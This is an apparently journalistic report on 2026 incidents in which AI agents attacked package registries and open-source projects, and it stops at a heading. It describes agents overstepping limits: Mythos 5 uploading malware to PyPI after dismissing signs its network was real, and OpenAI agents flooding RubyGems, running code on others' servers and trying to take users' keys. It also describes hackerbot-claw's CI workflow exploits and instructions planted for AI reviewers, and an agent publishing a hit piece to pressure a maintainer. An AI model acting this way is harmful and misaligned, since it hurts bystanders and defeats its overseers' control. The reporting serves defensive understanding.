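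The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic describes only one of them, a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. When the company set up the scanner, it had apparently assumed that PyPI packages were safe to install. The package's hidden code copied the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had prepared, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

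The other 14 systems may well have been automated scanners too. Anthropic mentions that such scanners were installing the package, and hardly anyone else had a reason to type its name, which came from an invented document. If so, the first machines to run an obscure malicious package are mostly the ones that search for malicious packages. That is useful as long as those machines have nothing worth stealing. Sinan Can Demir lost no credentials to the myNetwork dropper because he ran it in a container, but the security company's scanner had credentials that the malware could reach.

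PyPI removed the package quickly by human standards, and nobody had to complain first. But the removal came too late for the security company, because an automatic installer can act within minutes of publication. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic doesn't say whether the security company was one of the two.

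### How the model dismissed its own warning

Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered whether the network might be real. It correctly reasoned that if it was, uploading the malware would mean attacking real people, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution."

Mythos 5 then concluded that the network was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections. Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for a website's identity so that other computers can trust an encrypted connection to it, and the ones Mythos 5 encountered were genuine. The systems' clocks showed 2026, which the model also treated as proof that somebody had staged the environment, although the year was correct.

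Both arguments rest on mistaking something unfamiliar for something fake. A language model's training text ends some time before its release, so in ordinary use it will keep encountering dates and names that are new to it. A model that treats these as signs of a simulation could conclude almost anywhere that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues later found the argument about the year in Mythos 5's answers about the myNetwork maintainer, so it was not limited to one run.

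Mythos 5 did not return to the question, even when scanners began to install the package. The installs were new evidence that the upload had reached the outside world, but the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

### Whether the test or the model was at fault

Anthropic judges all three of its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that gives a model tools and instructions. An alignment failure would mean the model itself was disposed to act in ways its developer did not want.

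Anthropic points out that the models had been told to attack a system and assured that they had no internet access. It argues that test environments often imitate real companies closely, so a realistic target would not have shown the models that anything was wrong. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. It had also switched off the filters and monitoring that come with its generally available models, and says these would have blocked the behaviour.

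The package could reach people only because the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic had thought they were offline, and it admits that somebody should have checked the network before the tests began and watched the logs while they ran.

It explains less well why Mythos 5 went ahead. The prompt gave the model a reason to think that nothing was real, but Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 correctly sensed that it was on the open internet and then reasoned its way back to a simulation. Stopping inside a simulation would have meant failing an exercise, which is much less serious than what the model did by going ahead on the real internet, where it harmed people who had nothing to do with the test. An agent that gave weight to this difference would have required much better evidence of a simulation than an unfamiliar certificate.

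The UK test is further evidence that the behaviour came partly from the model and not only from operators' mistakes. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had not been falsely told they were offline, yet Mythos 5 still reasoned that real developers were part of the exercise and treated them that way. The institute made mistakes too, including a faulty prompt, but they differed from the other organisation's mistakes, and the same model behaved similarly in both cases.

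Anthropic concedes some of this. It says that the boundary between the two kinds of failure is blurred, and that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. It plans more training on this point.

Anthropic says the incidents are consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was a real company and carried on. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model, the newest, stopped when it realised that its target was real. The warning deserves more weight than this pattern, because the models faced different scenarios and the research model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before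 it stopped. Mythos 5, the second newest, continued and caused damage after recognising the danger.

### The flood on RubyGems

On 11 May 2026, the security company Mend's scanning tool flagged more than 120 new malicious gems (Ruby packages), according to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. The next day Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and is on the RubyGems security team, announced that the registry was dealing with "a major malicious attack". He wrote that hundreds of packages were involved, "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits", and that the team had been working on them for hours.

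That day RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. It described the traffic as a DDoS attack, in which many machines overload a service with requests. But Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" by newly created accounts, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. His description fits the later findings better.

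Early reports disagreed about the target. Cybersecurity Help says it was Mensfeld's employer, Mend, probably from misreading his word "us". Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* says it was the registry's engineers and staff. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* says it was RubyGems itself and that its users do not seem to have been targeted. The last two accounts are compatible, and nothing published since supports Mend as the main target.

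On 13 May RubyGems reported that the spam had stopped. It kept registration closed until 16 May so that it could first tighten rate limits on account creation and put a firewall in front of the site.

The security company Socket studied one cluster of the gems and named it GemStuffer. According to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), the gems fetched pages from British local government websites, packed the contents into new gems, and published those on RubyGems. The pages were already public, and nobody could explain why an attacker would go to such trouble to collect them.

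### How many packages there were

Published figures for the campaign range from just over a hundred to tens of thousands, mostly because they are counts of different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Gems that Mend's tool flagged on 11 May | Mend |
| More than 150 | Gems in the cluster that Socket studied | The Hacker News |
| More than 500 | Gems that RubyGems removed on 13 May | Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* |
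| More than 2,000 | Gems that the agents submitted on 11 and 12 May | Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* |
| Tens of thousands | Gems from thousands of accounts, within 24 hours of the first alert | Mend |

The first three counts are partial and date from the week of the attack. Three researchers reviewed the gems in September and counted more than 2,000, which is the best estimate of the total. That figure excludes two smaller, later batches of 5 gems on 26 and 27 May and 83 on 18 June.

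Mend's figure is far higher than any other source's. Mensfeld's double role gave the company a close view of the response, so the figure may have a real basis, such as uploads that RubyGems blocked or deleted before outsiders could count them. But Mend's article also advertises the product that raised the first alert. The researchers' figure is safer to use, though it could be too low if some gems disappeared before they looked.

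### How researchers traced the gems to OpenAI

For four months, the public did not know who was responsible. On 11 September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx blamed a large number of OpenAI agents working at the same time. Kitts and colleagues examined the publicly available gems and talked to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a site that builds manuals for Ruby packages. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds.

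The researchers offer three kinds of evidence. First, they ran a sample of the gems through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result doesn't point to OpenAI. It is also weak evidence of a swarm, because a human spammer could have had a chatbot write the gems.

The names are more specific evidence of a link to OpenAI. Hundreds of the gems have "oai" in their names, 15 give "oai" as their author, and one has a contact address that begins with "openai". Names are easy to fake, and a few matches may be accidents. In "fooaid503724d", which is on the researchers' list, the "oai" could be the last letter of "foo", a word programmers use as filler, followed by "ai". That can't explain most of the list, because so many of the names begin with "oai". Somebody who wanted to frame OpenAI could have chosen such names, but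 would then presumably have drawn attention to them, and nobody did so publicly until September.

The best evidence is a resemblance to another incident. In May and June, agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes how they used it as a bulletin board to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions during a timed web research exercise. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own.

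The agents that uploaded gems in June sought 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. Those that uploaded gems in May sought different files of a similar kind, mostly from British councils. 1,397 of the gems mention a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Many also mention example.com, a dummy address that the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similar files and methods the most convincing part of the case.

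Some of these clues are stronger than others. Programmers everywhere use example.com in tests, so its appearance is weak evidence, and the retrieval service is open to others too. The 49 shared files are much harder to attribute to chance, but they tie only the June batch, 83 of more than 2,000 gems, to the wiki. The link between OpenAI and the flood in May depends more on the names and the shared methods.

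The dates are some evidence that the gems are connected to the wiki incident. According to Willison's timeline, activity on the wiki surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The 83 gems appeared on 18 June, during that week. The flood of gems began on 11 May, the same day that Kitts and colleagues first saw OpenAI's agents try to edit a public wiki.

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in the May incident and called their work benign, Constantin reported on 14 September. RubyGems said that it could not tell who had written the gems. The confirmation makes the attribution to OpenAI solid, but it does not establish that the agents wrote every gem in the count. It is also unclear what OpenAI was using the agents for. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) refers to agents that the company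 was testing, while Kitts and colleagues call them only internal agents.

### What the agents were after

The gems collected meeting calendars and agenda pages from three London boroughs, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Constantin adds that in June the agents tried out ways of reaching a US Securities and Exchange Commission dataset on counties. This looks like research, and a person or an automated exercise had probably given the agents questions that these sources could answer.

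The agents seem to have used Ruby's public services to get pages they could not fetch directly. When someone publishes a gem, RubyDoc.info can build a manual for it, and the build can run scripts supplied by the gem's author. The agents wrote scripts that made RubyDoc.info's servers fetch council pages for them. Other gems carried the results back to RubyGems, where the agents could presumably read them. If the agents' own web access was restricted, as it seems to have been on the wiki, that would explain why they fetched public documents so indirectly. This explanation is an inference from the code, and only OpenAI's records could confirm it.

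Socket concluded that these gems "do not appear designed for mass developer compromise", as quoted by The Hacker News. It found that many had few or no downloads, and that their code was repetitive and noisy. They had names like "oailamtest1", whereas an attacker who wants victims would choose an attractive name, or one that resembles a popular package, and hide the harmful code. The campaign abused a package registry, but most of it was not a supply-chain attack in the sense of tampering with software to reach its users.

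Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a flaw in the registry's server that nobody had reported at the time. An API key lets a program act on a user's behalf, and some keys allow it to publish packages. An attacker who stole one of those could release a malicious version of a gem that thousands of people already trust. The researchers don't know whether the agents got any keys or why they wanted them. The agents may only have wanted more accounts to publish from, but a stolen key could do the same damage whatever the motive.

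The agents also used Ruby packages against their own developer, OpenAI. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents exploited OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a product that stores packages for a company's internal use. The agents set up a message board there, and its first post is dated 12 May, the second day of the flood.

OpenAI's word "benign" may be accurate for the tasks, such as looking up the agenda of a council meeting, but it poorly describes the methods, which included running code on other people's servers and trying to take other people's keys. Willison quotes an agent's comment in the code of one gem. It begins "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark", where "exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data from a system. The comment shows that the agent had this label available while it worked, but it doesn't prove that the agent understood it was doing wrong, since models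 also imitate the labels that security researchers put on such code.

If OpenAI's account of the tasks is right, the agents on RubyGems had been told to find information, and they attacked the registry because it kept them from getting an answer. Several commentators explained the UK incident by saying that a system told to hack will hack. That explanation fits Mythos 5, which had been told to hack in both the UK test and Anthropic's, but it would not account for the RubyGems attack.

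### The work left to registry staff

ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) gives a rough baseline for RubyGems' normal intake of 29,100 gems between 5 October and 4 November, or about 940 a day. The agents submitted more than 1,000 a day on 11 and 12 May. If the spring was as busy as the autumn, they roughly doubled the registry's intake for those two days. Nearly all of the gems they added were junk that somebody had to find and remove.

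Closing registration stopped the flood, but it also prevented legitimate new users from opening accounts for four days. Removing the gems took less time than understanding them. The flaw that the agents had tried to exploit stayed open for more than two months, until RubyGems fixed it in July, and Kitts and colleagues say that its discovery then had nothing to do with the agents' gems. Those gems had contained evidence of the flaw in May, but they looked like spam. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, records one of the "oai" gems as malware and dates from 7 July, eight weeks after the flood.

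The staff did all this without knowing whom to ask. When the researchers published their report, they said OpenAI had not yet told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. Anthropic did better with the PyPI incident. Although it too had missed the attack while it was happening, it found the incident in its own records, began contacting the affected organisations three days later and gave PyPI's team the technical details.

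Willison also asks how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. Registries may not be able to tell from their own records. In November, for example, RubyGems fixed a different flaw, which had let anyone with a publishing key run code on the registry. No source connects this flaw with AI agents. The maintainers searched a month of uploads and found no sign that anyone had used it. ThreatRoundup reports that they could not rule out earlier attempts because the registry had not kept its logs for long enough.

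## Pull requests aimed at automated build systems

On myNetwork, the malware could not reach users until the maintainer merged it. Some projects lack this protection without their maintainers realising it, because their automated build systems run code from strangers' pull requests with access to the project's secrets. An attacker who finds such a project doesn't need a merge and may have the secrets before a maintainer reads the pull request.

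In late February 2026 an account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent, searched for projects with this weakness and got its code to run in at least four of them. In March and April another attacker tried the same attack on hundreds of projects, mostly without success.

### How a build system gives its secrets away

GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, follows workflows, which are files listing the steps to run when something happens in a project. Some steps need secrets, such as the package registry key used to publish a release or the token used to label a pull request. A token is a password for programs, and anyone who holds it can change things in the repository.

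A workflow that handles pull requests can start in two ways. The ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, runs a stranger's code without the project's secrets, while the privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the workflow access to them. The privileged trigger is useful for chores such as labelling, and it is safe as long as the workflow never runs anything the stranger wrote.

The mistake is to use the privileged trigger and then download and run the proposed code, usually to test it. The code that runs can include build steps, test scripts or anything else in the repository, according to the security company Plerion (2026). A related mistake is to paste text the stranger chose, such as a file or branch name, into a command, because the computer may then treat part of the name as an instruction. Some workflows also start whenever anyone posts a certain comment, without checking who posted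 it.

These attacks happen too fast for a reviewer to stop them. When hackerbot-claw attacked a project run by the software company Datadog, its code ran 15 seconds after it opened the pull request, according to the timeline in *When an AI agent came knocking* by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. Closing the pull request doesn't stop the attack either. On 27 February an account called MegaGame10418 opened one on the security scanner Trivy and closed it 61 seconds later. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* concludes that the project's secrets had most likely reached the attacker within ten minutes.

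### What hackerbot-claw attacked

The hackerbot-claw account dates from 20 February. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The profile also described a catalogue of 47 kinds of weakness that the agent searched for. Varun Sharma, co-founder of the build-security company StepSecurity, published the main report on the campaign on 1 March (Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*). An OpenSSF advisory of the same date, Robinson's *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), rated the threat high.

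The reports name eight target repositories:

| Repository | Did the attacker's code run? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Yes | Theft of a token that could change the repository |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Yes | Workflow failed later, when it tried to save its changes |
| Trivy | Yes | Defaced front page, during a larger break-in |
| datadog-iac-scanner | Yes | Harmless commit on a side branch |
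| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Probably | No known damage |
| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | Partly | Main attack failed because of an encoding error |
| Ambient Code's platform | No | AI reviewer refused the planted instructions |
| datadog-agent | No | AI system that sorts bug reports refused the planted instructions |

The attacker needed several tries even where it succeeded. Sharma counts six pull requests to awesome-go over 18 hours, the first four of which failed. At RustPython, one of two pull requests never reached the vulnerable step, because that step ran only when a change needed reformatting.

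Published counts of the campaign differ, mostly for simple reasons. Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests, two issues (bug reports or requests) and eight comments across nine repositories. They used the account's activity log, which GitHub's servers still returned after the account had disappeared. Theirs is the most complete count, although the ninth repository remains unnamed. Sharma lists seven targets and leaves out datadog-agent, where the attacker opened only issues. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts six projects and 14 pull requests up to 28 February. Adding the two RustPython pull requests, which Sharma dates to 2 March, gives seven projects and 16 pull requests.

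The number of successes depends on what counts as one. Sharma's article variously gives four, five and six out of seven, and InfoQ (2026) repeats the figure of five. Cohen lists only Trivy, awesome-go and Akri as confirmed. Datadog's own post-mortem confirms a fourth. The Microsoft case would be a fifth, but the evidence for it is that a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. RustPython would be a sixth only if a command that ran but failed to deliver the attack counts as a success. Later reports have exaggerated the record further. For example, Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* credits hackerbot-claw with seven successful attacks, although the one on Ambient Code clearly failed.

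### What happened at Trivy

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it in their build systems. The faulty workflow had been in Trivy's repository since October 2025. BoostSecurity's scanner detected the problem on 29 November, three months before anyone is known to have exploited it.

On 28 February hackerbot-claw's code ran in Trivy's build system. Nineteen minutes later, somebody used a stolen token to put a jokey message on the project's front page, claiming to have revoked the token and wrongly telling the maintainers they were safe. Just after midnight on 1 March, somebody deleted years of releases, renamed the repository, made it private and left an empty one in its place. Installations that relied on downloads from GitHub stopped working. Malicious versions of Trivy's add-on for a code editor had also appeared on a public marketplace.

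Sharma blames hackerbot-claw for all of this, and StepSecurity repeated the claim after a second attack in March, but the timing is evidence against it. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* preserves a timeline that a Trivy maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. It shows unauthorised use of the token beginning at 12:01 UTC on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request to Trivy. MegaGame10418 had attacked the same workflow about 12 hours before that first use.

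The two accounts could still have belonged to one attacker, and the maintainer at first thought this likely. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, later found that hackerbot-claw's software signature and behaviour differed from those in the other events. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at Wiz, quotes this finding on a site that tracks the incident (ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*) and labels as false the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. Aqua's finding deserves more weight than the maintainer's first view because it came from a longer investigation. Most likely, MegaGame10418 stole the token and hackerbot-claw exploited the same vulnerability a day later.

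Some evidence supports hackerbot-claw's claim that it revoked the token. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that scheduled jobs using the token began to fail at about 06:08 UTC on 28 February, a little over two hours after the message. Proulx takes this as a sign that Aqua had replaced the token, but Aqua says it replaced its credentials on 1 March. In any case, whoever deleted the releases still had working access.

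The worst damage came on 19 March, when the attacker published a Trivy release that stole passwords and keys from any machine that ran it. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company had missed some credentials on 1 March, and the attacker still had them. The attacker also redirected all but one of the version labels on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. More than 10,000 workflows refer to it, Proulx writes, and most would have fetched the malware without any change on their side. The malware was available for almost 12 hours. Its code attributed it to TeamPCP, a criminal group, which Aqua considers plausible but not certain.

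None of the sources shows that an AI agent carried out the March attack. It is relevant here because it began with a workflow that ran a stranger's code with access to a powerful token.

### More than 500 pull requests from one attacker

On 2 April the security researcher Charlie Eriksen exposed another campaign, known as prt-scan after its branch names. An account created that evening had opened its first malicious pull request two minutes later and opened more than 475 in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* gives a lower count of 256, probably because it appeared during the campaign.

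Wiz then found five earlier accounts, the oldest active from 11 March, and attributed all six to one actor. Four accounts used email addresses that are variants of one mailbox, and the other two used variants of another. The method links the two groups, which used the same branch naming pattern, pull request title and software signature. Somebody could have copied these features, but few people knew of them before April, so the attribution is fairly strong, although it does not reveal who the person is.

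The attacker searched for projects with the privileged trigger, copied each one and put credential-stealing code in a file that the build system would probably run. Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects and yielded only a temporary GitHub token, but the attacker also obtained some keys for cloud services and published 106 malicious versions across two npm packages that shared a maintainer.

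Larger projects, including the error-tracking service Sentry and the Linux distribution NixOS, blocked the attack. Wiz credits requiring approval before a newcomer's code runs, letting only certain people start workflows, and starting workflows only when particular files change.

### What a 10% success rate means

A failure rate above 90% matters much less to an attacker who can open 18 pull requests an hour than it would have to the XZ attacker, who spent more than two years on one project. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. For example, if an attempt costs $1 and 10% succeed, each compromised project costs the attacker an average of $10. If better defences cut the success rate to 1%, the average rises to $100, which is still cheap for a project whose releases reach thousands of people.

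If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, seven attempts give the attacker a better than even chance, and 22 give about 90%. When *p* is 1%, 475 attempts still give about 99%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but GitHub may ban the account partway through, and projects that copied the same faulty workflow will tend to be compromised together.

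Wiz's upper limit for the success rate is 10 per cent, and it applies to projects the attacker had selected because they used the privileged trigger, not to open-source projects in general. A hobbyist's expired token and a working cloud key each count as one success. The attacker's gains depended almost entirely on the few projects that held something valuable, and many of the best-known targets withstood the attack.

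Opening more pull requests also raises the risk of detection. The campaign went unnoticed for three weeks while the attacker was opening dozens of pull requests, and Eriksen exposed it on the day the attacker began opening hundreds. hackerbot-claw opened only 16 and got its code to run in about half of the repositories it attacked. Choosing targets well was more productive than trying everywhere, though an attacker with an AI agent may soon be able to choose targets well and still attack many of them.

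### How autonomous the attackers were

Much of the case for hackerbot-claw's autonomy comes from the account's profile. Pillar Security describes its self-description, the model it claimed to use and an automatically updated page of results, all of which anyone could have written. In Pillar's full report, Cohen calls it only "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* calls it "a fully autonomous exploitation engine", but Upwind also thinks a penetration tester, someone who tests a system's security by attacking it, was probably behind it.

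The attacks are better evidence that a language model was involved. The attacker fitted its technique to each project's workflow and revised its attempts after failures. In the issues it opened at Datadog, the attacker tried to override specific instructions that Datadog had given its AI system, so the attacker had apparently read them. But a skilled person with a chatbot could have done all this. A person could open sixteen pull requests in four days, and the 18 minutes between the two attempts on Datadog's scanner were long enough for a person to step in.

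Hackerbot-claw was very probably an AI agent, but how much a person directed it is unknown. Nobody has published a record of what it wrote as it worked, like the one investigators could read for Mythos 5.

The evidence for autonomy in prt-scan is weaker. Wiz infers the use of AI from the attack's speed, the code's match to each project's programming language, and the code's natural style. It puts the speed at about seven pull requests an hour, but its total of 475 in 26 hours works out to about 18 an hour. An ordinary script could reach either rate, and the software signature matches a common Python library for sending web requests.

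The earlier waves used a fixed script, and even the later ones contained odd errors, such as a Rust build file in a Python project. Wiz found that the attacker misunderstood GitHub's permissions and included whole stages that could almost never work. An agent that checked its results would probably have dropped those stages. Most likely, a person of modest skill used a model to write the code and a script to send it out. Such a person could not have prepared hundreds of tailored attacks a few years ago, and it makes little difference to the targeted projects whether an agent or a script opened the pull request.

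### Repairing the workflow

The safest fix is to keep a stranger's code away from the project's secrets. Hamsen and colleagues advise projects to avoid the privileged trigger altogether. Tests can run under the ordinary trigger, without secrets, and a separate workflow can handle routine tasks without running the proposed code. A workflow that must handle a file name or branch name should pass it as data and never paste it into a command.

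Hamsen and colleagues recommend giving a secret only to the step that needs it, which helps but may not be enough. In one prt-scan case described by Wiz, the attacker's code found only a GitHub token at first, but it kept running in the background and captured part of a cloud credential minutes later, when a test step loaded it. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) advises splitting a workflow into several jobs, each with only the secrets it needs. This offers better protection because GitHub normally runs each job on a fresh machine, so code left running in one job cannot monitor the next.

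Permissions determine how much an attacker gains if separation fails. The awesome-go workflow only checked the quality of contributions, yet its token could change code and merge pull requests. The token stolen from Trivy was more dangerous because it did not expire after the run and at least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects used it. GitHub has given new organisations and repositories a read-only token by default since February 2023, but older ones kept their existing setting, and any workflow can request broader permissions. Wiz found that two of the five stages in the prt-scan attack needed write access, which the stolen tokens usually lacked.

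Datadog's vulnerable workflow had write access, and hackerbot-claw used it to add a commit. But organisation-wide rules prevented any direct change to the main branch or release tags, and no critical secrets were within reach. Datadog merged a fix 11 hours after the first pull request, after which only members and owners could start the workflow with a comment.

Requiring approval before a newcomer's code runs would also have stopped many of these attacks, provided that the approval covered workflows with the privileged trigger and that somebody checked the build files before approving. A maintainer who approves everything to see the test results gets little protection. An attacker who has earned trust with a few honest contributions may no longer need approval.

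If an attacker's code has run next to secrets, the project has to replace every secret the code could have reached, as well as repair the workflow. Trivy's maintainers replaced only some of theirs and lost control again within three weeks. They later reset all their credentials and apologised. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk wrote, "We did not meet the standard expected from us."

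## AI agents that build reputations and put pressure on maintainers

Projects that require approval before a newcomer's code runs may drop that requirement after one or two merged pull requests, which an AI agent can get quickly. In the first half of 2026, maintainers dealt with three agents that submitted many changes or fought over changes they had submitted. Nobody reported malware in these cases, but each agent tested maintainers' trust in people they had never met.

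### Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, said it had six or more merged pull requests on OpenClaw, and wanted to contribute to "high-impact" projects. OpenClaw is free software that runs an AI agent on a personal computer and lets it act across the internet with little supervision. The agent also emailed other maintainers to offer its services. In about two weeks, its GitHub account opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and maintainers merged some of them.

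Lawson works for Socket, the security company that later studied the RubyGems flood. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that his email led Socket to warn that agents able to send so many pull requests could prepare the ground for supply-chain attacks on important projects. An agent would first build a record of useful work, which the article calls "reputation farming", and an attacker could later exploit the trust it earned.

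None of the agent's known actions was an attack. Its emails read like a freelancer's sales pitch, so its operator probably wanted paid work for it, or attention. Someone preparing an attack like the XZ backdoor would have had little reason to tell maintainers they were dealing with a machine. Nobody has published the agent's instructions, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent chose the projects and decided to send the emails.

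The record was also very thin, with 103 pull requests spread over 95 repositories, at least 87 of which received exactly one. Jia Tan worked on a single project for 14 months before merging changes there without help, and Lasse Collin granted that access because he needed somebody to share the work. A single accepted bug fix earns nothing close to that access, even if repeated across 95 projects.

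Small merges earn an account some trust. They can get it past an approval rule for newcomers, and they give it a record that works as a reference. Kai Gritun was already using its record this way when it told Lawson, a stranger, about its work on OpenClaw. A maintainer who sees that other projects have accepted an account's code may read its next change less carefully.

An attacker who approached 95 projects at once could also learn from the replies which maintainers merge without asking questions and which are overworked and grateful for help. An agent could then keep up a friendly correspondence with just those few for a year, at little cost to whoever ran it. But the maintainers would still decide how fast to trust the newcomer, and if one of them exposed the account, the others would hear of it.

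Socket's argument is therefore a sound warning about what others could do, but it gives little reason to suspect Kai Gritun. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so benefits from concern about them, but readers can check its reasoning without taking its word. Lawson learned that Kai Gritun was an agent because it told him so in an email. This is less reassuring, because an attacker's agent could omit that disclosure.

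### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In the same month, an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, the most widely used Python library for drawing charts, which has about 130 million downloads a month. Willison (2026) writes that the change responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for simple tasks suited to beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

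The agent behind the account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it from the pull request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent went through his own contributions to Matplotlib to make him look like a hypocrite. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it called the refusal discrimination. It searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

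Shambaugh took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog. The agent continued to send pull requests to other projects.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in a later post, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran it with OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

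The operator says the agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and open pull requests. They also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could follow along without getting messages. When it reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering an attack on Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. Their statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it appears between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

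OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be an asshole. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

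Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, though careful ones. The best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh found had continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. The post also appeared too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand. In support of the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, he cites an early estimate that such humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

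The activity record all but rules out a human working alone. It is much less useful for deciding between the other two explanations, because an operator needs only a minute to send an agent an order, and nobody outside has seen the messages between them. What the public knows about the instructions comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. The agent had posted a nearly identical copy of SOUL.md on its blog, but the operator could post there too, so the match adds little. Shambaugh is probably right that the agent acted without an order, since the operator gained nothing obvious from the attack. (Somebody did create a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders were responsible.)

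Even if the agent chose its target and wrote every word, a person had decided to let it publish posts that nobody had read. The operator said their only reaction to the complaints was to tell it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack.

This agent was easy to recognize as an AI. Its code looked machine-written, and Willison points out that its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a running joke among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh therefore knew from the start that the rant did not come from an obsessive human who might turn up at his house. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers' lists long before, and he had several free hours that day to write a public reply. He doubts that "the next thousand people" will be as prepared.

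After Shambaugh replied, Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that its reporter had generated with AI and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh had turned down a small speed improvement, and as a result had to correct two false accounts of himself in little more than a week.

### The agent in Fedora's bug tracker

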